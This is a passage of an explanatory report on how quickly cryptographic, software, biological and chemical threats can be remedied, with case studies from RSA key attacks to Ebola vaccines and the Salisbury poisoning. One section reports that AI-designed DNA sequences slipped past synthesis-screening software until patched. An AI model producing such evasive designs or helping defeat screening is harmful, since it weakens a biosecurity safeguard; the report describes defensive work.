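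In the November findings, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with human cryptographers, made it cheaper to forge signatures and factor keys in 1024-bit RSA, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). The number of bits is the length of the number an attacker has to factor, and keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. NIST told US agencies to stop signing with 1024-bit keys after 2013, so the findings mainly threaten owners who have not migrated in the thirteen years since. Those owners may also have less time than they thought, because in September the engineer Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt factoring software to graphics chips and factored an 896-bit number in ten days, as Eisele recounts.

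On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's new standards. The results describe an attack that would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Even so, the company said it was now somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run, which is awkward for organisations already moving to them.

Two days later the NSA and two other US government bodies disclosed that American AI companies had found weaknesses in current cryptography. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged a faster migration. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and are unrelated to the lattice results. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.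 Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods.

### The dispute over pausing the research

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The companies had not broken the main encryption methods but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. According to The New York Times, the NSA wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinates with the agency.

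The companies restricted access to their findings, kept their methods secret and added safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on common cryptography. They did not announce a pause in their joint statement, and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports care over what researchers publish and when, but opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and, as the article discloses, co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

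Both sides accept that migration takes years, but they disagree about how an adversary would get the attack and what speeds up the repair. Two hypothetical cases show how much depends on these questions.

In the first case, owners will finish migrating in four years whatever the laboratories do, and a foreign government will steal any attack one year after an American laboratory develops it. Systems are exposed for three years if the laboratory develops the attack now, and for two if it pauses for a year first. In the second case, the foreign government will discover the attack by itself in three years. Migration would take five years without a warning, but a warning based on American research cuts this to four. The research therefore reduces the exposure from two years to one, so a pause that prevents the warning does harm.

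The NSA's request makes most sense in the first case and Goldwasser's argument in the second. Since the request, the government has issued its warning, so more work on attacking the old methods would probably add little urgency, and it would create something worth stealing. Research on the new standards is more valuable. If they have a serious weakness, finding it in 2027 rather than in 2032 would spare many organisations a second migration. Green made a similar point in July, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, arguing that the middle of a migration is the best time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, unless it breaks all the candidates.

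A warning also has to be specific enough to use. An owner facing several years of migration work needs to know which systems to migrate first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the public and most security experts have only fragments of information, because those who know the details have promised to keep them secret. Guidance from the NSA helps partly. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that it lists unapproved methods to remove, without stating that any of them is broken, and suggests lengthening RSA keys to 3,072 bits as a stopgap for systems that can't move yet.

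### Controllers, medical devices and old routers

Machines that contain computers are slow to repair even when the flaw is ordinary and a patch exists. *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) tracked more than 100,000 internet-reachable industrial devices and found that fewer than 30% were patched within 60 days of a flaw's announcement. Operators usually wait for a planned shutdown to install patches.

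Repairs can take a long time even after a patch is ready. In July 2019 the security firm Armis announced eleven flaws, which it named URGENT/11, in VxWorks, an operating system inside many controllers and medical devices. The maker of VxWorks had patches ready, but a hospital can't install a VxWorks patch on an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein. The pump's manufacturer has to build the patch into its own software and test it, and then technicians have to update the pumps, often one at a time.

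In December 2020, seventeen months after the announcement, Armis found that 97% of the affected industrial devices it could see were still unpatched. In 2022 Palo Alto Networks, another security firm, examined more than 200,000 infusion pumps in hospitals and found that 52% were vulnerable to two of the 2019 flaws. Both firms sell protection for such devices, and their customers may not be typical. Even so, the median time to fix these pumps must have been well over two years, whereas companies usually fix flaws in their networks in weeks.

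Some devices will never get a patch. The FBI warned in 2022 that medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years, while manufacturers may support the software for a much shorter time. Home routers have the same problem. In 2025 the FBI described criminals taking over routers from around 2010 that no longer received updates, and using them to hide other crimes. The only complete fix is a new router, and many owners don't know they need one. In February 2026 CISA ordered US federal agencies to remove unsupported devices from the edges of their networks, but even they got up to 18 months to do it.

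These times are long compared with how fast AI is advancing. In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A hospital can't replace its scanners and pumps in that time.

### Isolation where no patch is possible

Owners can often keep attackers away from a flaw they can't remove. A hospital can put its pumps on a separate part of the network and let them exchange data only with the server that manages them. A power station can send readings out through a one-way link that physically can't carry commands back in. Filters can block known attacks before they reach the device, as firewall rules do for websites.

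Isolation counts as remediation if it blocks the attack, and owners can prepare it before anyone finds a particular flaw. But it is less reliable than a patch, because an intruder who gets into the protected part of the network can still use the flaw. Staff can also carry malware into an isolated network. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably got into the plant on USB drives, since the control systems had no connection to the internet. Isolation also removes remote access that engineers and doctors may rely on.

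It works best for equipment that has little need to communicate. A router has to connect to the internet to be useful, and encrypted messages have to cross networks that their owners don't control, so owners have to replace the router or finish the migration.

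## How fast biological threats can be countered

A licensed vaccine that is already in storage can reach people within days of an outbreak. Without one, the wait is much longer. COVID-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed against a new disease, and the first authorisation still came 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence (Joi 2022, *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?*). It took about two years to give half of the world's people a full course.

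An epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) has shown how much faster the response has become since then. It is caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Zaire type of Ebola virus. No vaccine against Bundibugyo virus was licensed when the government declared the outbreak on 15 May 2026. By 29 November the country had 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

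### Detection, sequencing and tests

The first delay in countering an outbreak is the time it takes to detect it. CEPI, a partnership that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, compared this delay across three emergencies in *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). The time from the first case, as later estimated, to the first report to the World Health Organization (WHO) was three months for the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, one month for COVID-19 and less than two weeks for Bundibugyo.

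Sequencing is now fast. A laboratory in Shanghai received a sample of the new coronavirus on 3 January 2020 and had its genome two days later. The sequence became public only on 11 January, so publication took longer than the laboratory work.

A test can be ready almost as soon as a virus's genetic sequence is known. A Berlin laboratory had a protocol for detecting the coronavirus by 13 January 2020. Countries differed greatly, however, in how soon they could test many people. South Korea and the United States both found their first case around 20 January and had the same sequence to work from. South Korea authorised its first commercial kit on 4 February. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty kits, and regulators did not let other laboratories use their own tests freely until 29 February.

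A test for the wrong virus can also cause delay. The most common frontline machine in the Bundibugyo response, GeneXpert, detects Zaire virus but not Bundibugyo. IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) reports that this substantially delayed the confirmation and isolation of patients. (IPPS, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, tracks how quickly the world develops countermeasures.)

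### Design, trials and authorisation

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, according to CEPI. The vaccine consists of messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule with instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus. To target another virus, researchers mainly have to change the instructions. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March 2020, 65 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

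Most of the remaining time went into finding out whether the vaccines worked. Pfizer and BioNTech gave about 43,000 volunteers either their vaccine or a placebo and then waited for people to fall ill. In the final analysis there were 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was

1 − 8/162 ≈ 95%.

A trial like this can't finish until enough people in the placebo group have caught the disease. It goes fastest where the epidemic is worst, and it may fail if health workers contain the outbreak first. In 2022 Uganda had an outbreak of Sudan virus, another relative of Ebola virus. Doses for a vaccine trial arrived when the outbreak was almost over, so researchers could not measure efficacy.

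If scientists know which immune response protects people, regulators can sometimes approve a vaccine sooner, because a blood test can show within weeks whether the vaccine produces that response. This is how Moderna could adapt its vaccine to the Omicron variant and get approval in what CEPI says was nine weeks. But this method relies on experience with an earlier version of the same vaccine. For Bundibugyo, CEPI says scientists still can't measure an immune response quickly.

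Authorising a COVID-19 vaccine took little time in 2020. British regulators examined the data as they came in and authorised the Pfizer vaccine 23 days after the first efficacy result.

### Manufacture, delivery and uptake

Governments paid companies to make COVID-19 vaccines before the trials had finished, accepting that they might have to throw the doses away. Manufacturers also made vaccines for Bundibugyo ebolavirus before trials had finished. Once it had the materials, the Serum Institute of India needed two weeks to make the first trial doses of a vaccine from the University of Oxford. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the institute had made about 620,000 doses by the end of November 2026. That may be enough for an Ebola outbreak, where health workers can vaccinate the contacts of each patient, but a respiratory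 pandemic needs billions of doses.

The table follows the COVID-19 vaccines from sequence to use. The second and third rows are about Moderna, and the authorisation is Pfizer's.

| Step | Date | Days after the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence published | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Vaccine designed | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| First volunteer vaccinated | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| Large efficacy trials begin | 27 July 2020 | 198 |
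| First efficacy result | 9 November 2020 | 303 |
| First authorisation, in Britain | 2 December 2020 | 326 |
| Half of the world has had one dose | Early November 2021 | About 660 |
| Half of the world has had a full course | January 2022 | About 730 |

For COVID-19 vaccines, the step from authorisation to wide coverage took longer than everything before it. Rich countries had bought most of the early doses, and India stopped exporting vaccines in spring 2021 to deal with its own epidemic. When half of the world's people had received a dose, only about 4% of people in low-income countries had. COVAX, a scheme to share vaccines, delivered almost two billion doses to 146 countries, but more slowly than it had planned. Gavi, a vaccine alliance that helped run COVAX, cites an estimate that those doses saved 2.7 million lives in low- and middle-income countries.

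Remediation took about two years for COVID-19, if it counts as complete once most of those exposed are protected. The response was less effective than this figure suggests, because many people caught the virus before they were vaccinated, and protection against infection faded within months. About 30% of the world's people never received a dose. Some had no access and others refused, so many people would have remained unvaccinated even if vaccines had been available everywhere.

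### Drugs and antibodies compared with vaccines

The quickest effective treatment for COVID-19 was a drug that hospitals already had. RECOVERY, a trial in British hospitals, enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020. Doctors randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several existing drugs. One was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades against inflammation. The researchers gave it to 2,104 patients and compared them with 4,321 who received usual care alone.

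On 16 June 2020, 157 days after the genome of the COVID-19 virus was published, researchers running Britain's RECOVERY trial announced that dexamethasone cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among those who needed oxygen without a ventilator. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen. British hospitals could use it the same day because it was already licensed and in stock, and doctors knew its side effects.

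Repurposing a drug skips most of the steps between design and delivery, but only if an existing drug works. The RECOVERY trial found that dexamethasone saved the lives of some COVID-19 patients, but it found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing. Dexamethasone didn't prevent infection, so people were still exposed to the virus.

Antibodies can protect or treat people immediately, whereas a vaccine needs time to train the immune system. The first antibody treatment made for COVID-19 received US authorisation on 9 November 2020, 303 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published and only slightly before the first vaccine. Antibodies are expensive, and patients usually get them by infusion or injection. They also bind to a small part of the virus, so a mutation can make them useless. By the end of November 2022, no antibody aimed at the coronavirus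 still had US authorisation as a treatment.

New drugs took even longer. The US authorised Pfizer's antiviral pill Paxlovid in December 2021, 711 days after the genome sequence of SARS-CoV-2 was published, even though Pfizer had started from a compound it developed against the related SARS virus of 2003.

In the DRC, researchers could start with existing treatments. The PARTNERS trial is testing the antibody MBP134 and the antiviral remdesivir against Bundibugyo. It enrolled its 200th participant 14 weeks after the outbreak was declared, making it the fastest randomised trial of Ebola treatments so far, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026).

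### Outbreaks with and without a vaccine in storage

Vaccine stocks differed greatly at the start of four recent outbreaks in Africa. The last column shows the time since the outbreak was declared or, for mpox, since WHO declared an international emergency.

| Outbreak | Vaccine at the start | Days to first vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2025 | Unlicensed, but trial doses in the country | 4 |
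| Zaire virus, DRC, 2025 | Licensed and stockpiled | 10 |
| Mpox, DRC, 2024 | Licensed, but stocks mostly abroad | 52 |
| Bundibugyo virus, DRC, 2026 | Early laboratory work only | 199 for a vaccine made for this virus (a trial of the Zaire vaccine began in October) |

Uganda could start a vaccine trial in four days because the late arrival of doses in 2022 had led to a better plan for the next outbreak. Researchers already had a protocol and a stock of vaccine ready.

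The DRC's Zaire Ebola outbreak of 2025 ended after three months with 64 cases, compared with 12,366 cases of Bundibugyo. Health workers had a proven vaccine from the second week of the 2025 outbreak and none in 2026, but this does not explain the whole difference. The 2025 outbreak was also in a remote area and the frontline tests recognised the virus, while the Bundibugyo response has to work in the middle of an armed conflict.

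A vaccine can be licensed long before it reaches the people who need it, as happened with mpox. Rich countries had had access for years to the vaccine, which was originally developed against smallpox. Cases in the DRC rose sharply in 2023, but the first large delivery didn't reach Kinshasa until September 2024, and vaccination began a month later. International buyers normally wait for WHO's approval, which this vaccine received only that September. The next delivery should be faster because there is now a global mpox vaccine stockpile, described in Gavi's *How a new global mpox vaccine stockpile could help the world respond* (2026).

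Deciding what to do with a stock that might work is harder. Ervebo, the licensed vaccine against Zaire virus, could give some protection against Bundibugyo, but its maker, MSD, has no data showing whether it does. WHO's advisers did not prioritize it in May 2026, but changed their recommendation on 31 July after new data suggested possible cross-protection. The stockpile's managers then released 70,000 doses, 20,000 for a trial and 50,000 for health workers, and the trial started in October. If Ervebo turns out to work, these months of caution will have led to avoidable deaths, but if it doesn't, vaccinating people earlier could have given them false confidence and made them less willing to take a better vaccine.

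### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021, the G7 countries adopted the 100 Days Mission, a target that would shorten the first part of this path. The aim is to have, within 100 days of a pandemic threat, accurate rapid tests, a first set of treatments, and a vaccine with emergency authorisation that factories can produce at scale.

Response times depend somewhat on the starting date. The 326 days for COVID-19 run from the release of the viral sequence, while IPPS counted the Bundibugyo response from WHO's emergency declaration on 17 May. Counted from the equivalent declaration in January 2020, the first COVID-19 vaccine took 307 days. More importantly, the count ends at authorisation, so a response could meet the target and still leave most people unprotected for another year.

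CEPI's plan depends on most of the work being done before the outbreak. CEPI wants researchers to study whole families of viruses, so that experience with one member helps against the others. It also wants vaccine technologies that already have tested factories and safety data, and laboratories, trial sites and regulators that can start immediately. Researchers would lack relevant experience with an unfamiliar virus from a neglected family, and a war or a shortage of money can disrupt the other preparations.

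*Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, by Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, fitted a model of the pandemic to excess deaths and then changed the date of the first vaccine. It estimated that a vaccine after 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths, or about 11 million with more manufacturing and stronger health systems as well. These estimates depend on how people would have behaved and how the virus would have evolved, neither of which can be known, but they suggest that faster delivery adds substantially to the benefit of faster development.

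According to IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026), the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Diagnostic tests are routinely not ready within 100 days, partly because developers can't get patient samples to check them with. Only three vaccine candidates against the priority diseases have moved to a later trial phase since the previous report. Excluding COVID-19 and two diseases newly added to IPPS's list, research funding for the priority diseases fell by 29% in the 2024 financial year.

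The Bundibugyo outbreak tested the mission four months later. CEPI activated its laboratory and trial networks within three days of the emergency declaration and awarded the first vaccine contracts within two weeks. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that the first volunteers received a vaccine 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic.

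On day 100, WHO had three tests on its emergency list, all of them laboratory kits. Several simpler tests for use near the patient were still under evaluation. Treatments were still in trials and two vaccines were in early safety trials, so the response had missed the 100-day target for both.

The first vaccine made for Bundibugyo entered an efficacy trial on 30 November, day 197. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports that the country had more than 7,200 confirmed cases by 13 September. Over 5,000 more have been confirmed since then, after both leading vaccines had entered human trials.

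Funding and logistics problems caused some of the delay. According to CEPI's briefing, survivor samples existed but could not be moved quickly across borders because the necessary agreements were not in place. In August, Lurie and Kelland wrote that the programme needed another $128 million to avoid delays to the late-stage trials. They also warned that surveillance and contact tracing were too weak to support the rollout of any effective vaccine.

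### The end of US support for mRNA projects

The US government was the largest funder of research on most of the diseases IPPS tracks. On 5 August 2025 the US health department, HHS (2025), announced that it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA, its agency for medical countermeasures. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) reports that the decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million, including a vaccine against H5N1 bird flu. IPPS notes that this sum is probably the contracts' maximum value, so the actual loss of funding may be smaller.

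Some contracts in their final stage could continue despite the cut, according to ABC News' *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding* (2025). The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) adds that the cut did not affect the department's other mRNA projects.

mRNA vaccines gave strong protection against severe illness and death, although their protection against infection fades. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that they do not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. But preventing severe illness and death is a good reason to have an mRNA vaccine ready for a pandemic, even if it can't stop the virus from spreading.

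Other funders have since filled some of the gap. In December 2025 CEPI agreed to pay up to 54 million dollars towards the final trial of a Moderna vaccine against H5N1, which had lost its US funding. It is also paying for Moderna's Bundibugyo vaccine, which entered its first human trial, in Canada, on 4 August 2026. The US State Department is among the backers of CEPI's Bundibugyo programme, which includes the technology that another part of the US government stopped funding. In the United States, a federal court has blocked some of Kennedy's changes to vaccine policy and an expert panel has unanimously backed Moderna's influenza vaccine, according to headlines in BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*, but neither decision brings back the cancelled projects.

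The effect on remediation time depends on the threat. For Bundibugyo, Oxford's vaccine, which uses a harmless adenovirus to carry the genetic instructions, reached volunteers about a week and a half before Moderna's. The loss could matter more in an influenza pandemic, because most influenza vaccine is still made in chicken eggs and takes months to produce. Having several fast technologies also protects against one of them failing.

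### Which steps AI shortens

AI is most useful before work on a countermeasure begins and in its early stages. IPPS describes models that predict the shapes of viral proteins, suggest targets for vaccines and antibodies, and search existing drugs for new uses. VaxSeer, a system from MIT, predicts which influenza strains a vaccine should target. For one of the main types of influenza, its choices did better than WHO's in nine of ten past seasons. CEPI is building a platform that will combine data from outbreaks, laboratories and trials to find promising vaccines sooner.

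IPPS concludes that AI is reducing development times "from years to months". That may be true of the research behind a vaccine, but it can't be true of the whole process from the appearance of a new virus to an authorised vaccine. For COVID-19, design took two of the 326 days, so even an instant design would have saved less than 1% of the time. The period from the first volunteer to the first efficacy result took 238 days, or 73% of the total. If AI had made design instant and also halved the 23 days between that result and authorisation by helping to prepare and check documents, the vaccine would have arrived about two weeks earlier.

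The 2026 outbreak fits this calculation. AI models had improved greatly since 2020, but a vaccine made for the virus still took more than six months to enter an efficacy trial. CEPI attributes the fast early steps to prepared vaccine technologies, factories and networks. AI may have helped in individual laboratories, though apparently not enough to shorten the timeline much.

AI could shorten trials indirectly. Better forecasts of where a disease will spread can help researchers choose trial sites that will produce an answer soon, and CEPI is funding such forecasts for Bundibugyo. If AI helped scientists find immune responses that reliably predict protection, regulators could authorise some vaccines without waiting for trial participants to become infected. That would save months, but scientists need human data to establish the link between immune response and protection, and regulators have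 to trust it.

Manufacturing has physical limits too. AI can improve a production recipe to get more doses from each batch, but cells still need time to grow and inspectors still have to check that the product is sterile. Public acceptance may be the hardest step to speed up. Many people who refused COVID-19 vaccines said development had been too fast, so a vaccine designed by AI in an afternoon could meet even more distrust.

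The best argument for AI is therefore that it lets researchers do the work before an outbreak. They could design vaccines for hundreds of viruses and test the most promising ones in animals and small human trials. If a Bundibugyo vaccine had already passed those tests in May 2026, health workers might have started an efficacy trial within days, as in Uganda. But testing remains expensive even as design becomes cheaper, and IPPS reports shrinking budgets and candidates stuck in early stages. Under those conditions, more designs would mostly lengthen the queue for testing, much as AI-written patches pile up in companies that install them slowly. The safeguards that keep general AI models from helping attackers can also block researchers who work on countermeasures.

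### A screening system repaired like software

One part of biosecurity is software that can be patched. Companies that make DNA to order use it to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft began examining whether AI-designed sequences could get past these checks, and found that many did. Screening prevents harm rather than remedying it, but the time it takes to fix the screening software can be measured, as with any other software.

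The researchers and the makers of the screening software worked on patches in secret for 10 months, according to Microsoft. They published the results in October 2025 in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025). GlobalSpec reports that the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second test. Three of the four software providers installed the update, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft-Led Study Exposes AI Biosecurity Gap as Patches Lift Detection to 97%*.

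This took longer than the 71 days PHP needed for its emergency patch, though nobody was known to be exploiting the gap. It took about as long as developing the first COVID-19 vaccine, but this fix did not have to reach billions of people. The 3% is only part of what remains unfixed, because DNA makers that don't screen their orders get no benefit from better screening software.

### Slowing the spread before a countermeasure exists

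During the months without a vaccine, people can still reduce infections. In Gavi's *Bundibugyo, the rare virus causing a deadly new Ebola outbreak* (2026), the epidemiologist Daniela Manno lists four measures: finding cases quickly, isolating patients, tracing their contacts and burying the dead safely. These measures work because Ebola viruses spread through contact with body fluids, mostly from people who are visibly ill. Health workers who find a patient early can warn the patient's contacts before they infect anyone else.

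Surveillance has to come first, since nobody can isolate patients they don't know about. Surveillance is harder when people pass on a virus before they feel ill, as they do with the virus that causes COVID-19. Testing sewage can show that such a virus is spreading in a city even if few people have seen a doctor, but it doesn't identify who is infected.

Masks and ventilation help against viruses that spread through the air. Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues tested masks in 600 villages in Bangladesh during the pandemic. Handing out and promoting masks raised the share of people wearing one from 13% to 42%, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell modestly, by about 9%. More than half of the people in the villages that received masks still didn't wear one, so the trial is better evidence about mask campaigns than about how well a mask protects its wearer.

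Ventilation removes virus from the air without requiring anyone to change their behaviour. If an infected person releases virus at a constant rate *E* into a well-mixed room of volume *V*, and the ventilation replaces the air *n* times an hour, the concentration settles at about

*C* = *E* / (*nV*).

Increasing ventilation from two air changes an hour to six cuts the concentration of airborne virus in a room to a third. Ventilation helps less when two people talk face to face, because the air between them has no time to mix with the rest of the room. Building owners can install it years before an outbreak, and it works against airborne viruses that nobody has identified yet.

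Distancing is quicker to introduce and can be very effective. Influenza almost disappeared in 2020 and 2021 while people stayed at home, and laboratories have confirmed no natural cases of the B/Yamagata lineage of influenza since March 2020. But closing schools and workplaces is like taking websites offline during the PHP emergency, because the risk returns when they reopen unless a countermeasure has arrived.

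## How fast chemical harm can be countered

A nerve agent can stop a person's breathing within minutes, so treatment helps only if it is already close by. Other poisons leave more time. Chlorine, for example, can make fluid build up in the lungs hours after someone inhales it. It has no antidote, so doctors can only give oxygen and support the patient's breathing until the lungs recover.

Cleaning up a contaminated place can take much longer than treating the victims. The cleanup after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, took almost a year.

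### What responders have to do, and how soon

Nerve agents block an enzyme that clears away acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals between nerves and muscles. Acetylcholine then builds up and overstimulates the body until breathing fails. Doctors give atropine to counter some effects of the excess acetylcholine, pralidoxime, which can get the enzyme working again if the patient receives it early enough, and a sedative such as diazepam to stop seizures. Patients who can't breathe also need a ventilator, sometimes for weeks. Hospitals treat poisoning by some common pesticides in much the same way, because these block the same enzyme.

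| Task | When it helps most | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Move people away and remove their clothes | First minutes | Nobody may realise that there is a poison |
| Give nerve agent antidotes | First minutes | The drugs may be too far away |
| Support breathing | As soon as breathing fails, then for days or weeks | Hospitals can run short of staff and ventilators |
| Identify the poison | Before treatment, if possible | Symptoms resemble those of common emergencies |
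| Clean up the area | Before people return | Teams have to find every contaminated place |

Responders can easily identify the chemical when a labelled tanker leaks, because the shipping papers list the contents. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) concludes that US emergency services can deal well with most industrial and transport accidents but would have more trouble with an attack. Civilian responders rarely have instruments that detect nerve agents, and the seizures and cardiac arrests they often see are almost never caused by one. Two apps that gave responders information about chemicals and terrorist threats closed in early 2023.

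Decontamination can begin before anyone knows what the poison is. Victims take off their outer clothes and wipe their skin with something absorbent. Tissues, paper towels or nappies will do, according to *Evaluation of US Federal Guidelines*, so people can start before specialists arrive. Decontamination also protects the staff who treat them. But if patients have to queue for it, they may get other treatment too late.

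De Rouck, Benhassine and colleagues (2025) studied such delays in *Impact of antidote quantity, timing and prehospital strategies*, using a computer simulation of a nerve agent emergency in a city. They varied when a specialist medical team arrived, how many antidotes it had, and whether ambulances took patients straight to hospital or first to a nearby treatment post. Prompt care could have saved 25 of the simulated victims, about a third of whom had been hurt in the crowd rather than poisoned. On average, 8 of the 25 died under the best conditions and almost 24 under the worst.

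In the model, deaths rose steeply if the specialist team took longer than about 11 minutes to arrive. Extra antidotes helped less when they came late, and taking victims straight to hospital usually saved more people than treating them nearby first. The 11-minute threshold depends on the model's assumptions, some of which come from animal experiments and expert estimates, so it may not apply to another city or poison. But few cities could count on getting a specialist team to the scene in that time.

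### Tokyo, 1995

At about 8 a.m. on 20 March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on three Tokyo subway lines. The Japan Times (2025) reports that 14 people died and more than 6,000 were injured. At 8:16 the fire department told St. Luke's International Hospital that there had been an explosion, so its doctors were preparing for explosion injuries instead of nerve agent poisoning.

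The police named sarin on television at 11:00, three hours after the release. In a later survey of hospitals and clinics, about seven in ten had first learned the name of the poison from that broadcast, after treating patients for hours.

St. Luke's hospital saw 641 victims that day. *Sarin Poisoning on Tokyo Subway*, by Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues, reports that five arrived with their breathing or heartbeat stopped, and that three of them recovered. So good hospital care can save some people who arrive close to death.

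The patients also brought sarin into the hospitals. The Los Angeles Times' *Luck Played Role in Aid for Victims* describes a nurse who needed hospital treatment after caring for victims. Doctors at St. Luke's later recommended in *The Tokyo subway sarin attack* (1998) that every Japanese hospital prepare a decontamination area and keep protective suits and masks. They also recommended planning emergency department ventilation when designing a hospital.

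### Salisbury and Amesbury, 2018

On 4 March 2018 the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed on a bench in Salisbury at about 15:45. Russian military intelligence had put a Novichok nerve agent on his front door. A police officer reached the Skripals within three minutes of getting the call, and paramedics soon followed. They suspected an opiate overdose, which was common in the area and causes similar symptoms.

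Hughes (2025), the judge who led the public inquiry, reconstructs Sergei Skripal's treatment in *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess*. A paramedic gave Skripal naloxone, which counters opiates. A second paramedic meant to do the same, but mixed up the vials after a bag fell over and injected atropine instead. This may have helped, since atropine is used to treat nerve agent poisoning.

That evening police and doctors searched for Skripal's name online and learned about his past, which made them consider deliberate poisoning. By about 04:00 on 6 March, 36 hours after the collapse, laboratory tests pointed strongly to a nerve agent or a similar chemical. The Skripals survived this delay because the hospital kept them breathing. Yulia left the hospital after about five weeks and Sergei after about ten.

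Meanwhile the poison was still on the front door. Three police officers in protective gear searched the house on the first night. One of them, Nick Bailey, probably touched his face or the inside of his goggles with a contaminated glove, and later spent 16 days in intensive care. Another officer stayed outside but fell ill after taking back a camera and torch he had lent to the team.

Almost four months after the attack, Charlie Rowley gave his partner, Dawn Sturgess, a bottle of Novichok that he thought was perfume. She sprayed some on her wrists at his home in Amesbury, near Salisbury, on 30 June. Rowley called an ambulance at 10:14, and when a paramedic arrived about nine minutes later, her heart had stopped. The crew restarted it, but she died on 8 July. According to Bevan Brittan (2025), the law firm that represented the ambulance service at the inquiry, Hughes found that nobody could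 have saved her, even before the crew arrived. Rowley had spilled some of the liquid on his hands and fell ill on the afternoon of 30 June. Paramedics and the hospital kept him alive.

More antidotes in Salisbury would probably not have saved Sturgess, because an ambulance could hardly have come faster. Finding the bottle earlier would have saved her. Officials had considered warning the public not to pick up unfamiliar objects but decided against it because they feared a panic. Hughes judged that decision reasonable given what they knew at the time. The authorities issued the warning after the second poisoning.

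The clean-up covered 12 sites. In May 2018, workers finished cleaning the shopping area where the Skripals had collapsed, but they did not finish Skripal's house until 1 March 2019, according to *Clean up work completed in Salisbury* (2019), a notice from Defra, the British environment ministry. The BBC's *Salisbury declared decontaminated after Novichok poisoning* reports that military personnel spent 13,000 hours on the work. People could therefore still have been exposed months later in some places, although police cordons kept most people away from the known sites.

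### Antidotes placed in advance

The US national stockpile takes about 12 hours to deliver most of its medicines, which is far too long for victims of a nerve agent. In 2002 the government began testing CHEMPACK, a programme that keeps containers of nerve agent antidotes in hospitals and fire stations. It became a national programme in March 2008. According to ASPR's *CHEMPACK Program*, a page by the government office in charge of the stockpile, there are 1,974 containers, and more than 90% of the population is within an hour of one.

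Local officials can open a container without asking the federal government, and the drugs treat the symptoms even if nobody knows which nerve agent caused them. A container designed for hospitals can treat up to 1,000 people, and one for ambulance crews up to 454. Six or seven hospital containers would therefore be enough for everyone injured in Tokyo, most of whom had only mild symptoms.

Getting the drugs to patients in time is harder. ASPR itself states that victims need them within minutes, and an hour's travel does not include the time needed to recognise the poison, decide to open the container and hand out the drugs. CHEMPACK is probably most useful to people with moderate poisoning and to hospitals that would otherwise run out. People with severe poisoning depend on the drugs the first ambulance carries.

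FEMA, the US disaster agency, acknowledges several of these problems in its planning guide *Availability of Medical Countermeasures*. It warns that most jurisdictions lack effective plans for moving the containers. The containers hold no protective clothing for responders, and many hospitals stock only enough antidote for a few patients. For drugs that no longer help after the first day, FEMA advises planners to treat the rest of the national stockpile mainly as a way to refill local stocks.

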